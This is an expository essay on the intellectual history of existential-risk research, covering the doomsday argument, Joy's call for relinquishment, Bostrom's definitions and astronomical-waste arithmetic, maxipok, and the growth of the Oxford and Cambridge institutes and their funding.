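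He started working on this problem in case his first assumption was wrong. The institute published the result, *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to design a machine whose goals stay benevolent while it rewrites its own program, in 2001. According to the later essays, he took some time after that to fully accept that his original project might have killed everyone. He still wanted to build the first superintelligence, but no longer regardless of the consequences.

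### Leslie and the doomsday argument

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, came to the subject with no stake in transhumanism. *The End of the World* (1996) surveys dangers that other writers had mostly treated one at a time, including nuclear and biological war, climate change, loss of the ozone layer, comets, nearby supernovae, nanotechnology, intelligent computers and high-energy physics experiments that might go wrong.

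Leslie also counted some philosophical ideas as dangers. If influential people came to believe that nobody has a duty to bring future generations into existence, or that life contains too much suffering to be worth continuing, they might not try very hard to prevent extinction. He put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and *Why the future doesn't need us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), brought that figure to a much larger audience. The figure is an informed guess, since there is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate it.

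The most contested part of the book is its defence of the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter had devised. The argument starts from the number of people who have lived so far, roughly 100 billion. Suppose humanity either dies out soon, after 200 billion people in total, or lasts a long time and reaches 200 trillion. Suppose also that early extinction has a 5% chance, based on ordinary evidence about threats such as wars and comets.

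Carter and Leslie then ask each person to reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The chance of being the 100-billionth person is one in 200 billion if humanity ends soon, and one in 200 trillion if it does not. The first chance is a thousand times larger, so the odds of early extinction, which were 1 to 19, become 1,000 to 19. This raises the probability of early extinction from 5% to about 98%, although nobody has learned anything new about wars or comets. Leslie stressed that the argument can only revise an estimate people already have, not produce one.

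Many philosophers suspect the argument is flawed, but they disagree about where. One objection is that a Stone Age hunter who reasoned this way would have been badly wrong. Leslie answered that some people have to be early, and that if everyone in history bet on not being unusually early, most of them would win. A more damaging objection is that a person has to exist before they can reason about anything. If a history with a thousand times as many people makes any given person's existence a thousand times more likely, this exactly cancels the shift, and the probability goes back to 5%. But the same reasoning favours any theory with an enormous population, whatever the other evidence. Leslie rejected this objection, though he conceded that his argument would be weaker if the future is not yet determined.

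The doomsday argument weakens the case for protecting humanity's future on the grounds that it could contain vast numbers of people. Suppose two possible futures seem equally likely at the outset, but one has a thousand times as many people as the other. A total utilitarian who thinks all those lives equally good values the larger future a thousand times more, but the doomsday argument makes it a thousand times less likely. The two factors cancel, so the larger future no longer dominates the calculation. Bostrom, who had written his doctoral thesis on this kind of reasoning, judged the doomsday argument inconclusive.

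### Joy's case for giving things up

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that humans would merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage, about people drifting into complete dependence on machines, troubled Joy. He then discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the passage deserved an answer.

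His article argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves, and because small groups or individuals could use them without rare materials or large facilities. He expected companies to develop them for profit, so no government would have the control that the United States had over the Manhattan Project. He expected machines with human-level computing power by about 2030 and thought molecular assemblers quite likely by about 2020.

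Joy had reread Drexler and found some of his safeguards naive. An active shield might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Joy thought the only realistic choice left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

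Joy took his precedent from biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme unilaterally, having realised that others could easily copy such weapons once they existed, and an international convention followed in 1972. The example does show that a great power can stop, but it is weaker than Joy made it look, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The convention had no inspections to prevent this. Joy did call for verification, on a scale he admitted was unprecedented, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

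Drexler and Vinge had argued that nobody could stop the technology. Most of Joy's article is about safety, but near the end he also asked whether people needed everything the technology promised. He wrote that immortality through robotics was only one possible utopia, and that people might prefer to pursue one founded on altruism.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who thought them impossible. But he objected to giving up broad fields of research. He argued that cancer patients would lose treatments because somebody might one day misuse the same science, and that any company or country that stopped would ruin itself economically. Nanotechnology, he added, was the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He thought a ban would drive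 the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people.

Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a proposed Foresight Institute guideline against building anything that can replicate in a natural environment, and he liked a design in which replicators carry no instructions of their own and must get them from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. Joy had proposed limiting only the technologies that are too dangerous, so the two men were closer than they appeared in their public quarrel. Kurzweil described their remaining disagreement as one about how narrow the limits should be.

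He took reassurance from computer viruses, which people had feared would destroy the networks. Defences had evolved alongside the viruses, and he put the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He thought that a deadlier threat would provoke a stronger response. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that programmers learned to stop viruses through thousands of infections, but nobody could learn from a replicator that had already destroyed the biosphere.

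Other technologists answered Joy too. Max More, for the Extropians, called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical, because people whom new medicine could have saved would die during the delay. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who worked on how people use information technology, thought that Joy and Kurzweil were both wrong to treat technology as if it advanced by itself. They pointed out that public protest had already slowed the spread of genetically modified food.

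These replies combine two arguments. The first is that nobody can enforce relinquishment. If that is the only objection, people should welcome any restriction that proves enforceable. The second is that the benefits are too great to lose, which means that even a perfectly enforceable ban would be a mistake. Drexler relied mainly on the first argument, while More and Kurzweil relied on both. A transhumanist has a much stronger reason to accept the second than someone who would be content with a billion quiet years on Earth.

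The field that formed over the next few years shared much of Joy's alarm but disagreed with him about the remedy. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. His proposal closely resembles Drexler's plan, and Beard and Torres note that Drexler became a full member of the new research community. The Singularity Institute also set out to build AI smarter than humans safely. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it wants an international agreement to halt progress towards such AI.

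## Bostrom's founding argument, 2002–2003

Bostrom presented an early version of his theory of existential risk in April 2001, at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked whether the text might become one of its white papers. The finished version, *Existential Risks* (2002), appeared in a journal founded in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The people he thanked for their comments included Joy, Leslie and Brian Atkins, who had helped to fund the Singularity Institute.

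Earlier authors had described many ways humanity could end. In 2002 Bostrom, then at Yale, grouped them into one category, existential risks, and proposed a rule for dealing with them. He complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about these risks. In 2003 he published an argument for ranking them above nearly every other problem.

### The 2002 definition

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. Having your car stolen is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life"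 or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The part of the definition about potential extends to humanity an idea that makes good sense for individuals. Bostrom counted a life sentence in prison as terminal because it leaves the prisoner little chance of living the life he aspires to. A prisoner knows what he wanted to do with his life, but humanity has no agreed plan, so anyone who applies the definition has to decide what humanity's potential is. The members of Cremer and Kemp's billion-year society might be living exactly as they wish, in which case they would have lost nothing by the standard Bostrom used for the prisoner.

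"Earth-originating intelligent life" also covers more than humans. If people gradually turned themselves into posthumans, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without any existential disaster.

The definition leaves out many horrors because they end. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be endurable for humanity, though terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. He acknowledged that the worst catastrophes in history, including the world wars and the Black Death, were tragic for the people they struck, but he called even these "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". That description makes sense only from the perspective of a very long future.

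Bostrom also gave two practical reasons for treating existential risks separately. People learned to manage fires and epidemics by surviving them, but nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. Protection from extinction is also a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits regardless of who pays, so markets tend to supply too little of it. A person with no interest in becoming posthuman could accept both reasons.

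### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends:

- **Bang:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. A terrorist might release tiny self-copying machines that eat the biosphere.
- **Crunch:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. A religious or ecological movement might take over the world, use surveillance to make its rule permanent, and stop technological progress.
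- **Shriek:** a posthuman world arrives, but it contains only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Someone might transfer his mind to a computer, improve it faster than anyone could follow, and impose his selfish preferences on everyone else.
- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value. Minds that never spend resources on play might outcompete those that do, until no one is left who enjoys anything.

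Except for the bang, Bostrom's categories of existential risk all describe ways a posthuman future could fail, by never arriving, arriving in a poor form, or decaying.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't mention posthumans, but his categories of crunches, shrieks and whimpers are based on a transhumanist view of humanity's potential. A reader with a different view could keep the definition but would have to rewrite those categories. Bostrom later proposed a new classification in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

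His essay "Transhumanist Values" (2003) is more explicit about why posthuman life matters. Beard and Torres quote its description of transhumanism's core value as "having the opportunity to explore the transhuman and posthuman realms". Bostrom thought such exploration might let people realise their ideals in ways their present biology rules out. This is a modest claim, since people can value an opportunity without being sure they will like what they find. The crunch category goes further, because it counts the permanent loss of that opportunity as a disaster even if nobody alive wants to take it.

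Bostrom gave crunches little attention. He thought them much less likely than bangs and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially. He ranked the bangs roughly from most to least probable: deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation that people may be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus, and finally asteroids and runaway global warming. He offered this order as a starting point for discussion, and much of it depended on Drexler's expectations about assemblers.

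Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. The figure includes crunches, shrieks and whimpers, so it isn't directly comparable with Leslie's 30%, which covers extinction alone.

### The cost of delay

In 2003 Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste* in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. The title refers to the energy of stars, which radiates into empty space when an advanced civilisation could be using it to support people with worthwhile lives. He estimated how many such lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of other star systems.

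His lower estimate assumes ordinary biological humans. The Virgo Supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If settlers could support 10¹⁰ people around an average star, slightly more than the Earth's present population, the supercluster could hold 10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people at once. If each person lived about a hundred years, there would be 10²³ lives per century. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so every second of delay means about 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives. Bostrom rounded this down to "over ten trillion".

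The higher estimate assumes simulated minds. Bostrom used other authors' estimate that a star-powered, planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology could perform 10⁴² operations per second. He assumed that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second and that simulating its surroundings would add little. Each star could then support 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster could support 10³⁸. That works out to about 3 × 10²⁸ lives lost per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

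Bostrom also mentioned a calculation by the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković that puts the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but set it aside because no known technology could come close to using energy as efficiently as it assumed. He said the exact numbers did not matter, only that they were huge.

The people in these estimates never exist, so their absence is a loss only on some moral views, most clearly total utilitarianism. The argument also assumes that their lives would be worth living. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, because people commonly think that most present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But a year earlier he had argued that a large, technologically advanced population does not guarantee a good future, and some of the scenarios he called "whimpers" involve posthuman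 civilisations that lose nearly everything of value.

The argument so far favours speeding up settlement, a conclusion Bostrom spelled out and then rejected. On this reasoning, an invention that brought settlement forward by one second would create more good lives than almost any charity could hope to save.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom rejected haste because galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades. If the usable future lasts one billion years, each equally valuable, and humanity is otherwise certain to survive, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of that future's value. An extra percentage point of extinction risk loses the same amount on average. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom could write that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of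 more than ten million years.

If survival is uncertain, an even longer delay is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives to use the future, *T* the length of that future and *d* the delay. The expected value is then *p* × (*T* − *d*). Suppose that waiting raises the chance of survival from 50% to 51%. Waiting is better as long as

0.51 × (*T* − *d*) > 0.50 × *T*

which means that *d* must be less than *T*/51. With a future of a billion years, that allows a delay of almost 20 million years.

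A ten-year delay would use up only a hundred-millionth of the billion-year future, so it would be worth accepting if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians.

The calculation assumes that waiting is itself safe. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom estimates that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, so a wait of ten million years would include about twenty such impacts. A utilitarian should be willing to accept a delay that long to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, but the figure is not a recommendation to wait ten million years. A delay helps only if it removes more danger than people face while they wait. Natural hazards are too rare to matter much over a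 few decades, but a nuclear war could easily happen in that time.

The argument also requires that humanity, once it reaches the stars, can expect to survive there for most of the billion years. If the risk of extinction stayed high every century, the expected future would be much shorter, and preventing one disaster would be worth far less.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the loss from expanding into space late, which he introduced to show that extinction would be far worse. According to the entry on *astronomical waste* in an effective altruism wiki, many later writers usually mean the loss from never expanding at all, as when Carl Shulman used the phrase for what would be lost if an asteroid wiped out humanity.

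### Maxipok

In 2002, Bostrom proposed that people acting on behalf of humanity as a whole should "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called this "maxipok" and presented it as a rule of thumb, since morality has other aims as well. He hoped it would persuade altruists to spend less on "feel-good projects" and more on work that could prevent the worst disasters.

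Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. No action can eliminate every existential risk, so the worst possible result of any action is an existential catastrophe. He joked that people who followed maximin would therefore start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

Under maxipok, only the probability of an okay outcome matters, not how good that outcome would be. This makes it easier to use than expected value, but it can also justify taking greater risks. For example, the low-technology society could gamble its billion good years on inventions with a 10% chance of a posthuman future. Staying that way permanently is a crunch, which has no chance of an okay outcome, so maxipok favours the inventions. It does so even if the posthuman future would be only slightly better than the billion good years, in which case expected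 value would favour leaving the inventions alone.

Bostrom could reply that this case is an exception to a rule of thumb. A real society could also wait thousands of years while keeping the option to develop the inventions later, and by his reckoning it would lose almost nothing. The rule fails only when a society must choose between a good life without advanced technology and a dangerous attempt to get it.

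### Differential technological development

Joy had wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies, but Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance. Weak enforcement might be good enough for a ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on machines that could copy themselves in the wild could end humanity.

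People can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore wanted protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, a policy he called differential technological development. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many independent powers could build offensive machines.

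Bostrom's policy allows force. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, that other laboratories would soon do the same, and that destructive replicators would be much easier to make than defences. Responsible countries would agree to temporary limits and thorough monitoring. If another country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should threaten or use force against it, even if it had not attacked anyone. He wanted the intervention to be no larger than necessary and suggested compensating the country's people.

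This example complicates the charge that Bostrom believed technology was unstoppable, because he thought determined governments could hold back an extremely dangerous technology for some time. But he gave little attention to what might happen if a government misjudged the danger and started a war over it.

Bostrom advised developing superintelligence early. He argued that people would "have to face" its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers by advising on policy and speeding up defences against nanotechnology. But developing nanotechnology first, he argued, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

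That is a reason to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology, if both are coming. It is a much weaker reason to develop superintelligence soon, because people might use extra years to work out how to control it. By the arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste*, waiting those years would lose very little of the future's potential value. Bostrom's advice also depended on his ranking of the dangers, with nanotechnology at the top and superintelligence fourth. Someone who reversed the ranking could use the same method to argue for delaying superintelligence.

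He also saw a strong case for developing surveillance, along with information technology and ways of increasing intelligence, because surveillance would make regulations easier to enforce. Yet he thought it might also help make a crunch permanent by protecting a bad world government from revolt. In a footnote, he admitted that dictators could misuse surveillance and hoped that citizens would be able to watch the watchers.

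### Three ties between survival and technology

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people should not blame civilisation or technology for creating large existential risks. He reasoned that, "because of the way we have defined existential risks", a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. He concluded that humanity has some chance of avoiding existential risks with technology, but that its chances without it would be "nil".

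The chances are nil only because the definition already counts life without advanced technology as a disaster. Bostrom did not believe that people without such technology would soon die out. He noted that humans had survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, and he thought the greatest risks of the next two centuries came from advanced technology itself. If the claim were about extinction alone, it would be false for any period short of a geological one. In his calculation, Sagan allowed humanity ten million years on Earth without any new technology.

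Bostrom's early work connects survival and technology in three ways, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

*Astronomical Waste* presents survival as a means to the technological future. It argues that humanity has to survive to fill the supercluster with good lives, and that the value of those lives is why extinction would be so terrible. People can reject this argument by denying that such a future is possible or that its absence would be a loss.

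**Technology is a means to survival.** A rocket carrying a nuclear bomb might deflect an asteroid, and a vaccine might stop a pandemic. Researchers can check this practical claim one technology at a time, and the answers will differ. The people of the billion-year society could want asteroid defences as much as any transhumanist does.

Stagnation is a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A society that permanently gives up the chance of becoming posthuman has suffered a "crunch", even if it is safe and happy. This follows from a decision about what to count as humanity's potential, so no discovery about asteroids or viruses could confirm or refute it.

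All three ties are reasons not to give up advanced technology forever, but they have different implications for delaying it. For a total utilitarian, delay matters a lot only if people urgently need a technology for protection, because settling space late loses so little value compared with extinction. Neither the value of the technological future nor the definition of a crunch gives a total utilitarian much reason to hurry.

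### What the argument needs

*Astronomical Waste* supports two conclusions: safety matters more than speed, and reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else a utilitarian could do. The enormous future populations matter only when comparing existential risk reduction with other causes. They cancel out when Bostrom compares safety with speed, because delay and extinction each remove a share of the same future. The table gives the delay worth accepting to lower extinction risk by one percentage point, assuming survival is otherwise nearly certain.

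| Assumption about the future | People alive at once | Acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated minds across the supercluster for a billion years | 10³⁸ | 10 million years |
| Biological people across the supercluster for a billion years | 10²³ | 10 million years |
| People on Earth only, for a billion years | 10¹⁰ | 10 million years |
| People on Earth only, for ten million years, as Sagan assumed | 5 × 10⁹ | 100,000 years |
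| Any of these, with future value discounted by 1% a year | as above | about 1 year |
| Only people alive in 2003 count, and technology could let them live indefinitely | 6 × 10⁹ | about 13 months |

Bostrom's argument holds without simulated minds. For readers who doubt that a computer program could be conscious, or that anyone could run 10²⁵ such programs around a star, he included an estimate that counts only biological humans. This estimate lowers the population by a factor of 10¹⁵, to 10²³ people, which is still more than enough to support his conclusions.

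Much of the connection with advanced technology depends on space settlement. Without it, preventing extinction is still extremely important to a total utilitarian. Newberry estimates in *How many lives does the future hold* that humanity can expect at least 100 trillion future lives even if it never leaves Earth, and one percent of that is a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the present population. But the billion-year society could contain as many people as a high-technology society confined to the same planet. A total utilitarian would then have to prefer the high-technology society because its members live better, rather than because there are more of them.

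Without total utilitarianism, the result depends on what replaces it. Bostrom pointed out that a person who cares about flourishing, relationships, noble character or beauty might reach the same conclusion, provided their view adds up value across people and does not discount value merely because it comes later. He thought that even these conditions could be relaxed somewhat, as long as an important part of what matters adds up in this way. Someone who thinks that the millionth settled star system would add almost nothing to the first thousand could still regard extinction as a terrible loss, but the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster would have little bearing on their view.

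Discounting matters more than Bostrom's brief remarks on it suggest. He wrote that his conclusion could survive some discounting, which is true at very low rates. But at a rate of 1% a year, delaying the whole future by one year reduces its present value by about 1%, as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk would. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it counts people's happiness for less the later they live, and the argument in *Astronomical Waste* depends on their being right.

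On a person-affecting view, Bostrom found that the priority of reducing existential risk depends on whether people alive today could live to enjoy the technological future. If they can't, extinction would shorten some six billion lives by an average of 40 years. He considered this a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important, but would not automatically come before everything else.

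Bostrom thought it unwise to assign less than a 1% chance to technology arriving in time to halt ageing and let people alive today survive for perhaps billions of years. They could therefore gain enormously. Extinction would take that future from all of them, and any who died before the technology arrived would also miss it. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should give more weight to developing the technology quickly, and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

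In 2002, Bostrom put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. For a population of six billion, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 60 million expected deaths, about thirteen months' worth. If everyone who lived to see the new technology could live indefinitely, a person-affecting utilitarian should not wait much longer than thirteen months to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, while a total utilitarian would wait ten million years. Some advocates of rapid AI development have since made similar arguments for speed.

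Bostrom had noticed this problem in 2002, before he wrote *Astronomical Waste*. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people then alive, he wrote, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would probably have died. His definition of a shriek depends on what is "desirable", so it does not determine whether those deaths make the outcome a shriek. He called this a profound problem about value and left it unresolved.

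## Institutes, effective altruist money and a revised definition, 2005–2024

When Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste* in 2003, existential risk was the subject of a few books and papers. Cremer and Kemp report that by 2021 donors had given hundreds of millions of dollars to the institutions that study it. Researchers there built methods for comparing dangers and rewrote the definition of existential risk. The newer versions no longer mention technology.

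### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, who saw this century as "make or break" for humanity, paid for it through the university's James Martin 21st Century School. The money was meant to last three years. Sandberg (2024), who was a researcher at the institute, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.

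Before it turned to extinction, the institute promised on its first website to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, a central concern of transhumanists. Sandberg attributes this focus partly to a lack of money. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work because somebody would pay for it. By about 2010 they had decided that enhancement would probably matter much less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI, and most of them stopped working on it.

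In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a collection of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and the institute held a conference on the same subject. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk, so specialists such as volcanologists could contribute without holding any view on posthumans. People from the older circles were also involved. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference, and Drexler joined the institute three years later.

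### Reasoning about disasters that have never happened

Researchers at the institute studied how to estimate the probability of an event with no precedent. Some of their arguments directed attention away from natural risks and towards technological ones.

Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. If these hazards had a 1% chance of killing everyone in any given century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower than 1%. However, nobody could observe a record that ended in extinction, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the resulting bias an "anthropic shadow". It weakens the argument, but Bostrom still thought that natural hazards were very unlikely to end humanity within a century. People have no comparable record of surviving engineered viruses or intelligent machines.

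Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg studied what happens when the experts might be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has one chance in a billion of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 that their calculation contains a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The total probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

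With these numbers, the first term is about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The risk is therefore about a hundred times what the physicists calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. The three researchers applied this reasoning to particle accelerators and, Sandberg reports, found earlier safety analyses somewhat flawed.

This is a useful warning against overconfidence, but it makes speculative dangers hard to dismiss, because someone can always doubt the reasons for dismissing them. The probability of disaster if the experts are wrong is also usually a guess.

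### Cambridge, new donors and AI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, with Martin Rees and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn among its founders. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the Oxford institute's administrator, and Sandberg calls the Cambridge and Oxford centres "sibling institutes". The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014. Cremer and Kemp write that it began with $10 million from Elon Musk, and that the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin later supported its $25 million programme on AI safety.

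Before these donors arrived, the Oxford institute had fairly little money. According to Sandberg's history, it received about £2.5 million from the Martin School up to 2014, £760,000 from individuals before 2016, and £0.9 million from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether insurers' shared models could all fail together. In total, this was a little over £4 million in ten years. Then Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

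Cremer and Kemp put Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute at "over $14 million". The two grants add up to £14.9 million, which was worth considerably more than that in dollars. They also calculated the foundation's total giving by subject up to 1 December 2021:

| Subject | Open Philanthropy grants |
|---|---|
| Potential risks from AI | $196 million |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $99 million |
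| Global catastrophic risks | $37 million |

AI accounts for almost three fifths of the total, although Cremer and Kemp caution that some of the AI grants are unrelated to existential risk.

The field began turning towards AI before the largest donations arrived, so the shift should not be attributed to donors. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired its first technical AI safety researcher that year. The largest donations came after the book had become a bestseller, though donors did determine how fast the work on AI could grow compared with everything else.

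### How effective altruists rank problems

Effective altruism also took shape at Oxford, around Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill. Ord had compared health programmes in poor countries and found that the best do many times more good per pound than the others. According to Sandberg, a donor who ignored these differences could easily lose 99% of the good a donation might have done.

Effective altruists extended this comparison from programmes to whole problems. They rank a problem higher if solving it would do a lot of good (importance), if extra work makes a difference (tractability) and if few people already work on it (neglectedness). The Oxford institute adopted nearly the same tests in 2016, when it announced that it would study questions that were critically important, unduly neglected and possible to make some progress on.

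Neglectedness can easily determine the ranking. Suppose solving either of two problems would do equal good, but the world spends $10 billion a year on one and $10 million on the other. If a 1% increase in spending brings the same progress on both, that progress costs $100 million for the first problem and $100,000 for the second, so a dollar does a thousand times more good on the neglected problem. Even if that problem were a hundred times harder, a dollar spent on it would still do ten times more good.

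The example assumes that the first people to work on a problem make the most progress. That is often true, but some problems are neglected because nobody knows how to begin.

Climate change comes low in this ranking, especially if importance means the chance of losing humanity's whole future. A famine that kills millions of people and then ends matters little by that standard. Climate change can still meet the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) counts a permanent and massive fall in the number of people the Earth can support as an existential catastrophe, even if extinction comes no sooner. But researchers in the field thought such an outcome less likely than a disaster involving AI or an engineered virus. In 2002 Bostrom had already put runaway warming near the bottom of his list.

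Climate change was also much less neglected. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom noted that many environmental scientists and economists already studied global systems, while a search of an academic database in August 2012 found fewer papers on "human extinction" than on dung beetles. The search understates the work on extinction, because a paper on nuclear winter or asteroids may not use the phrase. Bostrom worried that new money would go to minor risks that established disciplines could study by familiar methods, and that areas such as superintelligence, nanotechnology, totalitarianism and synthetic biology would lose out.

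This is a reasonable way to decide where one more researcher should go, but it is little help in deciding how much the world should spend on each problem in total. The result also depends on how importance is measured. Someone who counts deaths in this century would rank climate change much higher.

### Ten to the fifty-two lives

Bostrom's 2013 paper also estimates the value of reducing existential risk. The more cautious estimate assumes that nobody leaves Earth, that a billion people can live on it at any time for another billion years, and that each lives for a century. The future then contains 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10⁸ lives on average, which is, as Bostrom says, a hundred times the value of a million lives.

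The larger estimate assumes simulated minds throughout the part of the universe that humanity could reach. His cosmological figures imply roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ stars, compared with the 10¹³ in the supercluster he had used ten years earlier. If each star powers 10²⁵ minds for five billion years, the total exceeds 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. Bostrom allowed only a 1% chance that this figure was right. He then considered a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

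10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

In the published sentence, however, Bostrom wrote that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ and understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. The error does not weaken his argument, since either number is far larger than the population of the Earth, but it shows how little intuition helps at this scale.

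### Pascal's mugging

A well-known objection to this kind of calculation is called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to create a trillion happy lives in return. You think the chance that this is true is one in a quadrillion, so the offer has an expected value of a thousandth of a life, and you refuse. The stranger then raises the promise to 10³⁰ lives. Unless you become correspondingly more doubtful, maximizing expected value now means handing over the wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone who promised enough lives could take everything you own.

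Bostrom's calculation has the same form. It multiplies an enormous future by a change in probability so small that nobody could detect it. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that "extremely small chances" raise unresolved problems, but did not discuss them further.

One reply is that the danger is not tiny. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10–20%. If a large programme could lower that by one percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be 10¹⁴ even on the Earth-bound estimate, and the calculation would no longer depend on a probability like 10⁻²⁰. Each person working on the programme contributes only a small share of the reduction, but the same is true of people who vote or pay taxes. This reply is good wherever there is evidence that the programme works. Someone could give good evidence that a vaccine stockpile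 or an asteroid-finding telescope reduces the risk, but much less that an essay about superintelligence does.

Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This gives a reason to refuse the mugger, but a million separate dangers that each fall just below the threshold could together make disaster more likely than not. A third option is to become more sceptical as the promised number grows. This also gives a reason to refuse the mugger, but the same scepticism would apply to claims about a future with 10⁵² people.

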